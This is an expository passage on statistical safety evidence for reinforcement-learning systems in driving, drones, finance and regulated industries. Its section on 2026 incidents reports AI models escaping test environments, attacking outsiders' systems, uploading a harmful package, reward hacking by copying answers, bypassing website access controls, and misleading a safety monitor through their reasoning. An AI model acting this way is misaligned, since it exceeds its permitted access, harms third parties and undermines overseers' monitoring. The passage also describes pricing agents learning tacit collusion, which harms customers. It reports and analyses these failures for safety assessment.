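Driving policies have covered far greater distances, but mostly in simulators. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. In self-play, the policy learns by driving among copies of itself. The trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. It also outperformed earlier policies in recorded real traffic, although its training included no human driving.

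At an average of 20 km/h, 17.5 years of driving would cover about three million kilometres. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) puts the human rate in the United States at one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres. By this measure, a policy with no safety guarantee was several times safer in its simulator than human drivers are on real roads.

The comparison depends on how well the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. A policy trained only among copies of itself may drive as if others will make room for it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports this fault in policies trained by a team that wants to deploy a self-play policy in Tartu, Estonia. The team's policies also ignored stop signs and earned reward improperly at traffic lights. On outside benchmarks, they did worse than the policy trained by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues.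 *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern about self-play in general, since a policy that maximises reward may behave unpredictably around people.

Training on real traffic can correct some of this. In a benchmark used in *Argus* (2026), other vehicles rear-ended the vehicle driven by a self-play policy in 147 scenes. After further PPO training on scenes recorded from real traffic, the number fell to 13.

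Variety in training also helps, up to a point. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 43% of tests. The rate fell to 6% with 1,000 maps and 3% with 10,000, but 50,000 maps brought no clear further improvement (4%). For a policy trained on 100 maps, thirty minutes of human driving data reduced the rate from 29% to 17%.

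Published failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. The policy in *Argus* drove 106 simulated kilometres per infraction, compared with 12 for an earlier policy, but it reached fewer of its destinations. This result is not directly comparable with the figure of 17.5 years between incidents, because the two come from different tests that count different events.

On real roads, companies put conventional checks around such policies. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, trains its driving policy by self-play but does not let it control the truck directly. The policy proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and violations of other basic limits before the truck follows one. The company's statement gives no failure rate, and any such rate would describe the policy and the safety layer together.

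### What a clean record proves

A high success rate may still be too low for a machine that acts often. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. Designers therefore want a record with no failures, and need to know how long that record must be.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves at least a 5% chance of such a record is the 95% upper limit:

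(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. It gives the limit of 0.3% for 1,000 flights without a crash that appeared in the first section. For the racing drone's 13 solo flights, the exact formula gives 21%, so the true crash rate could be as high as one in five. All 33 of its perfect trials together would bring the limit down to 9%, if we could treat the different kinds of race as the same test.

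For driving, the rule gives the distance that a policy must cover without a failure to show that it is at least as safe as a human:

| Event | Human rate | Failure-free distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in San Francisco | 1 per 24,800 km | 74,000 km |
| Police-reported crash, United States | 1 per 800,000 km | 2.4 million km |
| Death, United States | 1 per 148 million km | 440 million km |

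*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reports the crash rates. The last row comes from a 2016 calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, which started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate that it matches that rate, a policy must drive 275 million miles without causing a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

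In practice, the test would probably take longer. A policy exactly as safe as the human average has only a 5% chance of covering the required distance without a failure. Even a policy that is ten times safer has a 26% chance of failing the test. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would have to drive more than 1.5 times the original distance to prove the same thing.

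The trials must also be independent. The 12 trials with four policy drones came from only three races, and one collision can end the race for two drones. Similarly, a thousand drives on the same road in good weather provide much less information than a thousand drives in varied conditions. A simulator can supply as many trials as the designer wants, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulator.

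A long record without crashes can still be excellent evidence. If a fleet of delivery drones made three million independent flights without a crash, we could be 95% confident that the crash rate was below one in a million flights. For many purposes, this would be more reassuring than a proof that holds only if the wind stays within an assumed limit. It would still not be a guarantee, because it is inferred from a sample.

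### Why a change restarts the count

The rule of three applies to a fixed policy in fixed conditions, and a change in conditions can greatly raise the failure rate. Geles and colleagues also trained policies without opponents, and these flew the fastest laps in simulation. When four copies of such a policy raced each other, they chose the same line and collided at the first gate 85% of the time. Solo test flights would not have revealed this problem, however many were flown.

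Training with opponents doesn't fully solve the problem. Geles and colleagues trained one group of four policies together, and these hardly ever collided with each other because each had learned to keep to its own line. When each policy raced against copies of itself, average completion fell to about 60% of the race. Their best policy completed about 90% of the race with four drones, the number it had trained with, but only 56% with eight. Drones avoiding obstacles have similar trouble with new surroundings. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), earlier methods either overfitted to one track or trained on such varied tracks that they did poorly on all of them.

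An updated policy also needs a new record, because a change in training can affect reliability in ways that don't show up in a simulator. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compared policies rewarded for winning races with policies rewarded for steady progress around the track. Both trained in the same simulator and flew on the same drones, but the policies rewarded for winning were more reliable in real flight.

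Frequent updates therefore limit how much safety evidence a fleet can collect for each version of a policy. RAND's 100 cars would cover about 2.9 million kilometres a month. If the developer updated the policy every month, that distance would be enough, at best, to show that a version's crash rate was below about one per million kilometres. That limit is low enough to compare with the rate of police-reported crashes, but not with the rate of deaths. An agent that keeps learning while in use never builds up a record for any fixed policy.

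If an update only changes how a car parks, the car's earlier record on motorways is still relevant. But engineers need a reason to believe that the update doesn't affect the car's other behaviour. This is hard to show with a neural network, because its parameters influence its behaviour in every state.

### Searching for rare failures

A developer can look for rare failures by searching old records or by recreating the conditions that make them likely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, did both in 2026 after several of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Such models learn partly through reinforcement learning.

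In the tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models then attacked outsiders' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

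Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted area. The table shows the share of runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person.

| Model | Runs with severe harm |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
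| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

The large difference between one in 23,500 and 82% is easy to explain:

P(failure) = P(dangerous situation) × P(failure in that situation)

The search of old records estimates the product, while the simulation estimates only the last factor. A model can have an almost clean record because it hardly ever meets a dangerous situation, even if it would usually fail in one. Each new version also needs its own test, since the rate in the table nearly doubled from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and doubled again with Mythos 5.

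Anthropic warns against taking the percentages literally. The program that ran the simulations tried to provoke harmful behaviour, so the rates are probably too high. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Nobody knows how often similar situations occur in ordinary use, so the figures can't be converted into a real failure rate. They do show that the tests before release had missed something. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a real environment with signs of a simulated one and had no permitted solution.

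### The causes that developers gave

Anthropic says the immediate cause was the configuration error in a test environment built by an outside partner. It also faulted the models for tending to explain away evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning when it examined the training. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of reinforcement learning episodes. Because the rate did not rise during training, Anthropic concludes that the rewards probably did not encourage this behaviour directly.

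Anthropic suspects a stronger link between training and attempts to break out of a test environment. Some training tasks have flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. To test the effect, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 on such tasks. In a simplified simulation of an attack on another company, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did.

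Reinforcement learning was also part of the remedy. Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by giving up when a task is impossible. Its biased reasoning averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. As with tail-aware training, this reduced the problem but did not rule it out.

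OpenAI reported that in July 2026, some of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test asked them to exploit software flaws, and they were looking for the answers. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages between the models that led them further off course. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among those 198.

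OpenAI then examined the models' training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the setup, gained access to the original and copied it. The copy earned a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs for the main model involved, agents probed systems outside the task more often as training went on.

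If the reward depends on the answer and not on how the agent got it, stealing the answer can earn as much reward as working it out. But OpenAI does not claim that reinforcement learning alone caused the attack, and its evidence would not support that claim. Language models also learn from large amounts of text, and a better-isolated test environment would have prevented the break-in whatever the models had learned.

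A model's surroundings can greatly affect how safely it behaves, as a truck's can. In early experiments, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in the company's products. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

### Failures that nobody notices

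The rule of three assumes that someone notices every failure. If monitoring detects only a share d of failures, a record of n trials without a known failure gives an upper limit of about 3/(d × n) on the failure rate. A monitor that detects one failure in ten therefore makes the limit ten times as high.

The 2026 incidents suggest that d can be low. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Most of them dated from May and June, and months passed before OpenAI noticed or reported them. In one case, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader marked some of the model's resulting answers as correct.

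Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Public lists of incidents have the same weakness and also depend on what companies choose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's. The list doesn't show how much each company's models did or how thoroughly each company looked for problems, so we can't conclude from these counts that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often.

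## Finance and business: where the missing guarantee matters

The main rules for automated trading don't require firms to prove that an algorithm is safe. They require firms to put limits around it and, in the EU, to test it. Surveys confirm that reinforcement learning is uncommon in finance. People often explain this by saying that no bank would trust its money to a method without a safety guarantee, but the surveys point to several possible reasons. Outside finance, companies use reinforcement learning for huge numbers of decisions, each of which can cost them only a little.

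### Why markets are hard to learn from

Exploring in a live market costs an agent money. If it makes 100,000 trial trades of $10,000 each and loses 0.05% on each in fees and price differences, learning costs $500,000. Even in the coin-betting game described earlier, which is far simpler than a real market, PPO still fell well short of the best stake after 100,000 training episodes.

Training on past prices costs much less, but past data do not show how the market would have reacted to the agent. Suppose the data show buyers for 1,000 shares at $50. A simulator can let the agent sell 1,000 shares at that price, but the data do not show what buyers would have paid for 50,000 shares or how other traders would have responded to such a large seller. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024) lists the many interacting participants and their unequal information among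 the defining features of financial markets. An agent trained without these reactions may learn to rely on prices that its own orders would have changed.

Maximising expected return can also lead an agent to risk ruin in a rare crash. Suppose a trader with $100 sells insurance against a market crash. The trader earns $2 in 99% of months and loses all $100 in the other 1%, for an average profit of $0.98 a month. A safe alternative always earns $0.50 a month. If the trader withdraws the profits and stops after a crash, selling insurance earns about $44 on average over five years, compared with $30 for the safe alternative. An agent that maximises expected return would therefore sell insurance, despite a 45% chance of losing all its capital within the five years.

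This risk may not appear in the training data at all. A three-year record has a 70% chance of containing no crash, in which case the strategy appears to earn a certain $2 a month. Replacing the average with a risk measure such as CVaR would not help in that case, because the data would contain no bad outcomes.

A longer record is likely to include more crashes, but more of it will be out of date. If a strategy earns 0.05% a day on average and its daily results have a standard deviation of 1%, it takes about 1,500 trading days, or six years, to distinguish the gain from luck with 95% confidence. By then, competitors may have copied the strategy, or interest rates may have changed enough to make it useless.

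### What the trading rules require

The US Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers and dealers that send orders to an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that break price or size limits, or that appear to be duplicates. The same controls apply whether the order comes from a person, a fixed program or a learning agent.

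*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the EU technical standards known as RTS 6, also covers the algorithm itself. The table compares the main requirements.

| | US Market Access Rule | EU technical standards |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | Credit or capital, price and size | Price, value, volume and number of messages, plus market and credit risk |
| Testing the algorithm | Not specified | Before use and after substantial changes, separately from live trading |
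| Emergency stop | Not specified | A "kill" function that immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Yearly check | Review of the controls, with certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment and a validation report that senior management approves |

An EU regulation requires a firm's development and testing methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", including under market stress. The regulation does not require a mathematical proof of this, although the wording resembles an absolute guarantee. It also requires controls that would be unnecessary if the algorithm could never misbehave. For example, after an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee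 turns it back on.

These controls limit orders more directly than they limit losses. If a firm holds shares up to its $10 million cap and the price falls 30% before it can sell, it loses $3 million without breaking the cap. The kill function cancels unfilled orders, but the firm still owns whatever it has already bought.

The controls also have to work. In 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that Knight's safeguards had violated the Market Access Rule. Knight's program followed fixed instructions and did not learn, so avoiding reinforcement learning does not protect a firm from this kind of failure. Poor controls remain a problem. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the organisation that oversees US brokers, describes firms that set limits at unreasonable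 levels for their business or relied on several separate systems without considering their combined effect.

### What supervisors expect of learning algorithms

In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, non-binding guidance on how national authorities should apply the EU standards. ESMA notes that these standards do not specifically address AI, but concludes that algorithms must be testable and controllable. It lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change.

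This is difficult to reconcile with an agent that updates its policy after every trade. The simplest solution is to keep the policy fixed while the agent trades, retrain it separately and test each new version before use. This also avoids uncontrolled exploration with real money, but the agent adapts more slowly when the market changes.

ESMA also expects firms to have "hard blocks", which traders cannot override or avoid by splitting a large order into smaller ones. An agent could learn to split orders this way if doing so earned more reward, so firms need to combine the limit on each order with a hard block on the total, which is a simple shield.

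The demand for explanations may be a greater obstacle to reinforcement learning than the lack of a safety proof. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) endorsed ESMA's guidance in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026). It expects trading algorithms to be explainable and auditable, and expects firms to ensure that the algorithms "do not act unintentionally". A firm can cap a neural network's orders without knowing how the network works, but it needs some understanding of the network to explain its decisions. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by CCAF, a University of Cambridge research centre, 79% of regulators rated explainability as critical or important, while only 50% of financial firms had adopted methods for it.

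ESMA notes, however, that algorithmic trading is not currently classed as "high-risk", the strictest category for permitted AI under the EU's AI Act, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. Central banks worry more about how trading agents could affect the whole market. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make it more likely.

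### How many financial firms use it

Few surveys count reinforcement learning separately, but the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) does. It asked firms to describe their most advanced use of machine learning and one use in a critical business area. Reinforcement learning played a part in 10% of these uses, compared with 57% for methods based on decision trees and 19% for neural networks. The two questions drew 45 and 34 answers, so 10% is about eight uses. Because the figure covers only selected uses, it doesn't show what share of firms had adopted the method. Of the 168 firms contacted, 71 took part, and the two authorities warn that the results do not represent the whole industry.

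Other surveys provide only indirect evidence:

- In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of 118 firms used AI, but only 2% of their uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The report does not mention reinforcement learning among the common types of model.
- In Luxembourg, CSSF and BCL's *Thematic Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the financial regulator and the central bank, covers 461 institutions. They reported 402 uses of AI, of which only two were machine learning for algorithmic trading.
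- CCAF surveyed 352 financial firms around the world. It divides their AI into classical machine learning, generative AI and agentic AI, so reinforcement learning does not appear as a category of its own.

The most detailed evidence on trading comes from the Netherlands. AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reports that 80% to 100% of the algorithms four large traders used for liquid instruments, such as shares and futures, relied on machine learning. But the models only predicted prices, and the algorithms could take only a limited range of actions. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, the full report on this 2022 study, found no reinforcement learning at the firms, though some said trading algorithms might use it in the near future.

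That finding may now be out of date. AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports that 53% of 323 institutions used AI or planned to within a year, and that proprietary traders used it to optimise strategies as well as to predict prices. Some of this optimisation could involve reinforcement learning, but the category is too broad for us to tell.

Some evidence suggests that safety concerns hold firms back. In the 2024 UK survey, firms ranked the safety, security and robustness of AI models as the biggest constraint apart from regulation, followed by a shortage of skilled staff. In the 2022 survey, the biggest constraint was outdated computer systems. Those answers concern AI in general. For reinforcement learning, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) name three obstacles in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*: scarce expertise, the need for large amounts of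 data, and people's reluctance to trust decisions they cannot understand. They studied the US military, but the first two obstacles probably affect most banks too.

In CCAF's survey, 52% of firms were at least piloting agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps and, like standard reinforcement learning, usually comes with no formal guarantee of safety. CCAF found that firms mostly deploy AI where its value is established and "the risk of error is bounded". This suggests that firms care more about a reliable limit on losses than about a proof about the algorithm.

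### What limits the loss in business uses

Banks use reinforcement learning for *trade execution*, which means carrying out an order after someone else has decided what to buy or sell. *Idiosyncrasies and Challenges of Data Driven Learning in Electronic Trading*, a 2018 paper by J.P. Morgan researchers (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues), reports that the bank was running the second generation of such a system. Royal Bank of Canada introduced a similar product, Aiden, in 2020. J.P. Morgan's agent chooses how to place small orders over time, within a bounded set of actions. If a client wants 100,000 shares at about $50, the agent cannot decide to buy a million. If it pays 0.2% more than necessary, the mistake costs $10,000 on a $5 million order.

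Hedging is riskier because a bad hedge can expose a bank to a large loss. A bank that has sold options buys and sells other assets to offset what it may have to pay. In *Deep Hedging* (2019), Buehler, Gonon and colleagues trained neural networks to do this in simulated markets with trading costs. They minimised a risk measure such as CVaR instead of maximising average profit. Minimising such a measure does not cap real losses, so the bank still needs position limits and a simulator that includes sufficiently severe crashes.

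Outside finance, many uses of reinforcement learning involve large numbers of small decisions. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft uses it to match drivers with passengers. The algorithm learns while in use and estimates drivers' future earnings. Lyft tested it for weeks by alternating between the old and new methods, then introduced it throughout its business in 2021. The company estimates that it adds over $30 million a year in revenue. A poor match typically means a longer wait or a less profitable trip, and Lyft can return to the old method if results get worse. These limits on harm apply only to matching and not to the risk of a crash, since the algorithm does not drive the car.

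In such a business, expected return is a reasonable objective. Suppose a better matching policy gains 2 cents per trip on average, with a standard deviation of $5. Over a million independent trips, the total gain is $20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $5,000. *A Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Hosni and Asuai, 2026) likewise recommends standard reinforcement learning for high-volume, low-risk uses. This reasoning fails if one fault affects every decision. A software error that cost $1 on each of the million trips would cost $1 million, so the company still needs monitoring and a way to switch the agent off.

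Inventory decisions are also much easier to simulate from past data than trades. In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon used such a simulator to train agents that decide how much stock to order. They assumed that the amount ordered does not affect customer demand, so the simulator can replay past demand and calculate what would have happened with a different order. Their method outperformed standard approaches in simulations and in real use. If an agent orders 500 unwanted items at $20 each, the company loses at most $10,000 plus the cost of storage and disposal. A cap on each order limits this loss, although running out of an essential medicine could do harm that the purchase price does not reflect.

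Companies have also tested or used agents that affect customers directly. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports field experiments on Alibaba's shopping site Tmall, where minimum and maximum prices limited what the agent could charge. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube used reinforcement learning to recommend videos from a catalogue of millions. One irrelevant recommendation costs the company very little, but thousands of recommendations can have a much larger effect on a viewer, and a limit on the cost of each one does not control that effect.

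### Agents that learn to keep prices high

Pricing agents can also harm customers while making money for the companies that use them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning agents set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. Each round, an agent saw all prices from the previous round, chose one of 15 price levels and received its own profit as reward. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

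In the main version, two sellers had costs of 1 per item. Normal competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The researchers measured how far the agents moved from competition towards monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means monopoly. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for a wide range of learning settings. At a gain of 80%, each seller earned about 40% more than it would have under competition. In one setting, adding competitors reduced the gain without eliminating it, from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

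High prices alone could mean that the agents had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the earlier high price. The first agent usually lost more during this price war than it had gained from the extra sales. Human cartels keep their members from undercutting each other in the same way, and the agents had learned to do this from profits alone.

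A spending limit would not detect this behaviour, because the sellers are not losing money. A maximum price would help only if it were close to the competitive price, which depends on customer demand and competitors' costs, and the seller may know neither. A constrained MDP or a shield has the same problem, because the designer must first define which prices count as a violation. Each company's own figures would show its agent performing well, while customers pay higher prices.

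The experiment does not show that real pricing agents usually collude. The agents typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their strategies, which would take more than a thousand years at one price change a day. Companies could train agents in a simulator, but agents trained separately might not collude when they compete with each other. Prices also depend on the learning rule. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared agents that learned only from the price they had charged with agents that also calculated what other prices would have earned. The second method led to much lower prices, close to the competitive level in some versions.

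*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. This pattern fits weaker competition better than it fits software that merely helps each station understand its customers. However, the researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, and they did not know whether it used reinforcement learning.

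Trading agents can also learn to weaken competition. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders with private information about an asset's value. Competition normally pushes such traders to act on their information aggressively, which moves the price towards the asset's true value. The reinforcement learning agents traded less aggressively and earned higher profits than they would have under competition, without agreement or communication.

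The simulations produced this result in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, the agents learned to punish a competitor that traded too aggressively, much as the pricing agents did. With more noise, they could not reliably detect such a competitor, but they still avoided aggressive trading because of a flaw in how they learned. After a few unlucky losses from aggressive trading, an agent rated it poorly and stopped trying it, so it never corrected the rating. Preventing the agents from punishing each other might therefore not restore competition.

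The AFM had already cited research on manipulation and collusion as a reason to monitor reinforcement learning closely if trading firms adopt it. The EU standards require each firm to check its own trading for signs of market manipulation, but an agent that merely trades less than it would under competition may never place a suspicious order. To detect this, a supervisor would probably have to compare data from several firms and estimate how they would have traded had they competed.

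## Law: approval, liability and decisions about people

A trading firm in the EU can test its own algorithm and then start using it. The maker of an airliner, a pacemaker or, in Europe, a car first needs official approval, which requires evidence that the approving body accepts. Regulators have mostly not settled what that evidence should be for reinforcement learning.

### Aircraft

Engineers certify conventional flight software by tracing the code back to written requirements and testing it against them. This doesn't work for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposes "learning assurance". Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) requires a developer to show that the training data are correct and representative, and that the model handles new situations and stays reliable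 in all foreseeable conditions.

The guidance covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that can act by themselves while a person supervises and can override them (Level 2). It concentrates on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and begins to address unsupervised learning, where the examples have no labels. It defines reinforcement learning but leaves it to a later update. Reinforcement learning will probably be difficult to cover because much of learning assurance concerns data that engineers can inspect, and a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, which change whenever its policy does.

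Aviation software has an assurance level that depends on the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) down to D (minor) and E (none). EASA will at first exclude supervised learning from levels A and B, and accept unsupervised learning only at level D, because nobody has yet worked out how to show compliance with some of the stricter objectives. A policy that steers an airliner would normally belong at level A or B. If EASA is at least as strict about reinforcement learning as about supervised learning, it will not approve such a policy at first.

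EASA published its first proposal for binding AI rules in November 2025. The proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that by September EASA had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

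EASA (2026) has proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which EASA describes as operating with little or no human intervention in real time. The developer of a learned autopilot therefore has draft guidance to work from, but no binding rules written for reinforcement learning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration started with individual projects. It examines each one and uses an "issue paper" to set out the questions the project raises. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that stop learning before use from systems that continue to learn.

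### Cars, machines and medical devices

Regulators in other industries pay more attention to what a system does, and whether it changes after approval, than to how it learned.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. It suggests an indicative target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about three and a half years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night. The approval process therefore also relies on simulation, track tests and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk.

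The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. If a safety component has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body has to assess it. Machinery with such behaviour must also be unable to act beyond its defined task and movement space, which is close to a legal requirement for a shield. The wording leaves some doubt about whether these rules cover a policy that stops learning before the machine is sold.

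For medical devices, US law requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in December 2024 lets a manufacturer describe future changes to an AI device in advance, together with the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA has authorised this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a policy that the manufacturer retrains and retests every few months much better than an agent that learns from each patient, because the manufacturer would have to say in advance how that agent might change.

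Medical uses are still at an early stage. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes a hazard analysis of reinforcement learning for insulin injection, which three analysts carried out over about half a year. The technology was still a research project, so the analysts left out the conditions in which patients would use it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of many regulated products and systems used in areas such as policing, justice and public benefits. Three of these duties bear directly on learned policies:

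- **Risk management.** The provider must identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand.
- **Accuracy.** The system must reach a level of accuracy appropriate to its purpose and maintain it, and the provider must state that level in the instructions.
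- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. If it continues to learn in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its learning.

A provider can plan for some learning after sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the outset do not count as one.

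The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a developer should check the amended text. For aircraft and cars, the duties take effect through each industry's own rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, lists addressing the Act's high-risk requirements as the first objective.

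### Arguing that a policy is safe enough

Where no standard specifies which tests are sufficient, a developer can present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones until a test, calculation or inspection can support each one directly.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline such an argument for an agent that continues to learn in use. Traditional safety cases depend on predicting how a system will behave, which is difficult if its policy keeps changing. Bragg and Habli therefore argue from the condition the system is in, and divide the main claim into four:

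1. The system's current configuration is safe.
2. When it learns something and changes its behaviour, it introduces no new hazard.
3. If it cannot change safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
4. The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The second claim is the hardest to support, because the developer of a neural network policy would have to recheck the whole policy after every update. The third requires the system to detect danger in time, which means finding warning signs that appear before an accident.

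Bragg and Habli offer no evidence for any of the four claims and have no test case. They list seven open problems, including how to choose rewards and costs and how far to restrict learning. They suggest that too many restrictions could stop an agent from finding a safer way to act than its designers had thought of. They also raise the possibility that a system could update its own safety case as it learns, which they call "highly contentious". The system would then supply some of the evidence used to assess it.

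### A delivery vehicle that passed its general tests

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety cases, to reinforcement learning. The result, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, from setting safety requirements to deployment. Because the agent produces its own data, the developers write a training plan instead of collecting a data set. A separate team plans the final tests and keeps them secret from the developers, who therefore can't train the policy to pass them.

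Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle in Safety-Gymnasium that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, and loses 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting an obstacle. The developers tested the trained policy in 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 general trials and 250 that began close to the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified Markov model of the vehicle's behaviour, which it analysed with a program called PRISM.

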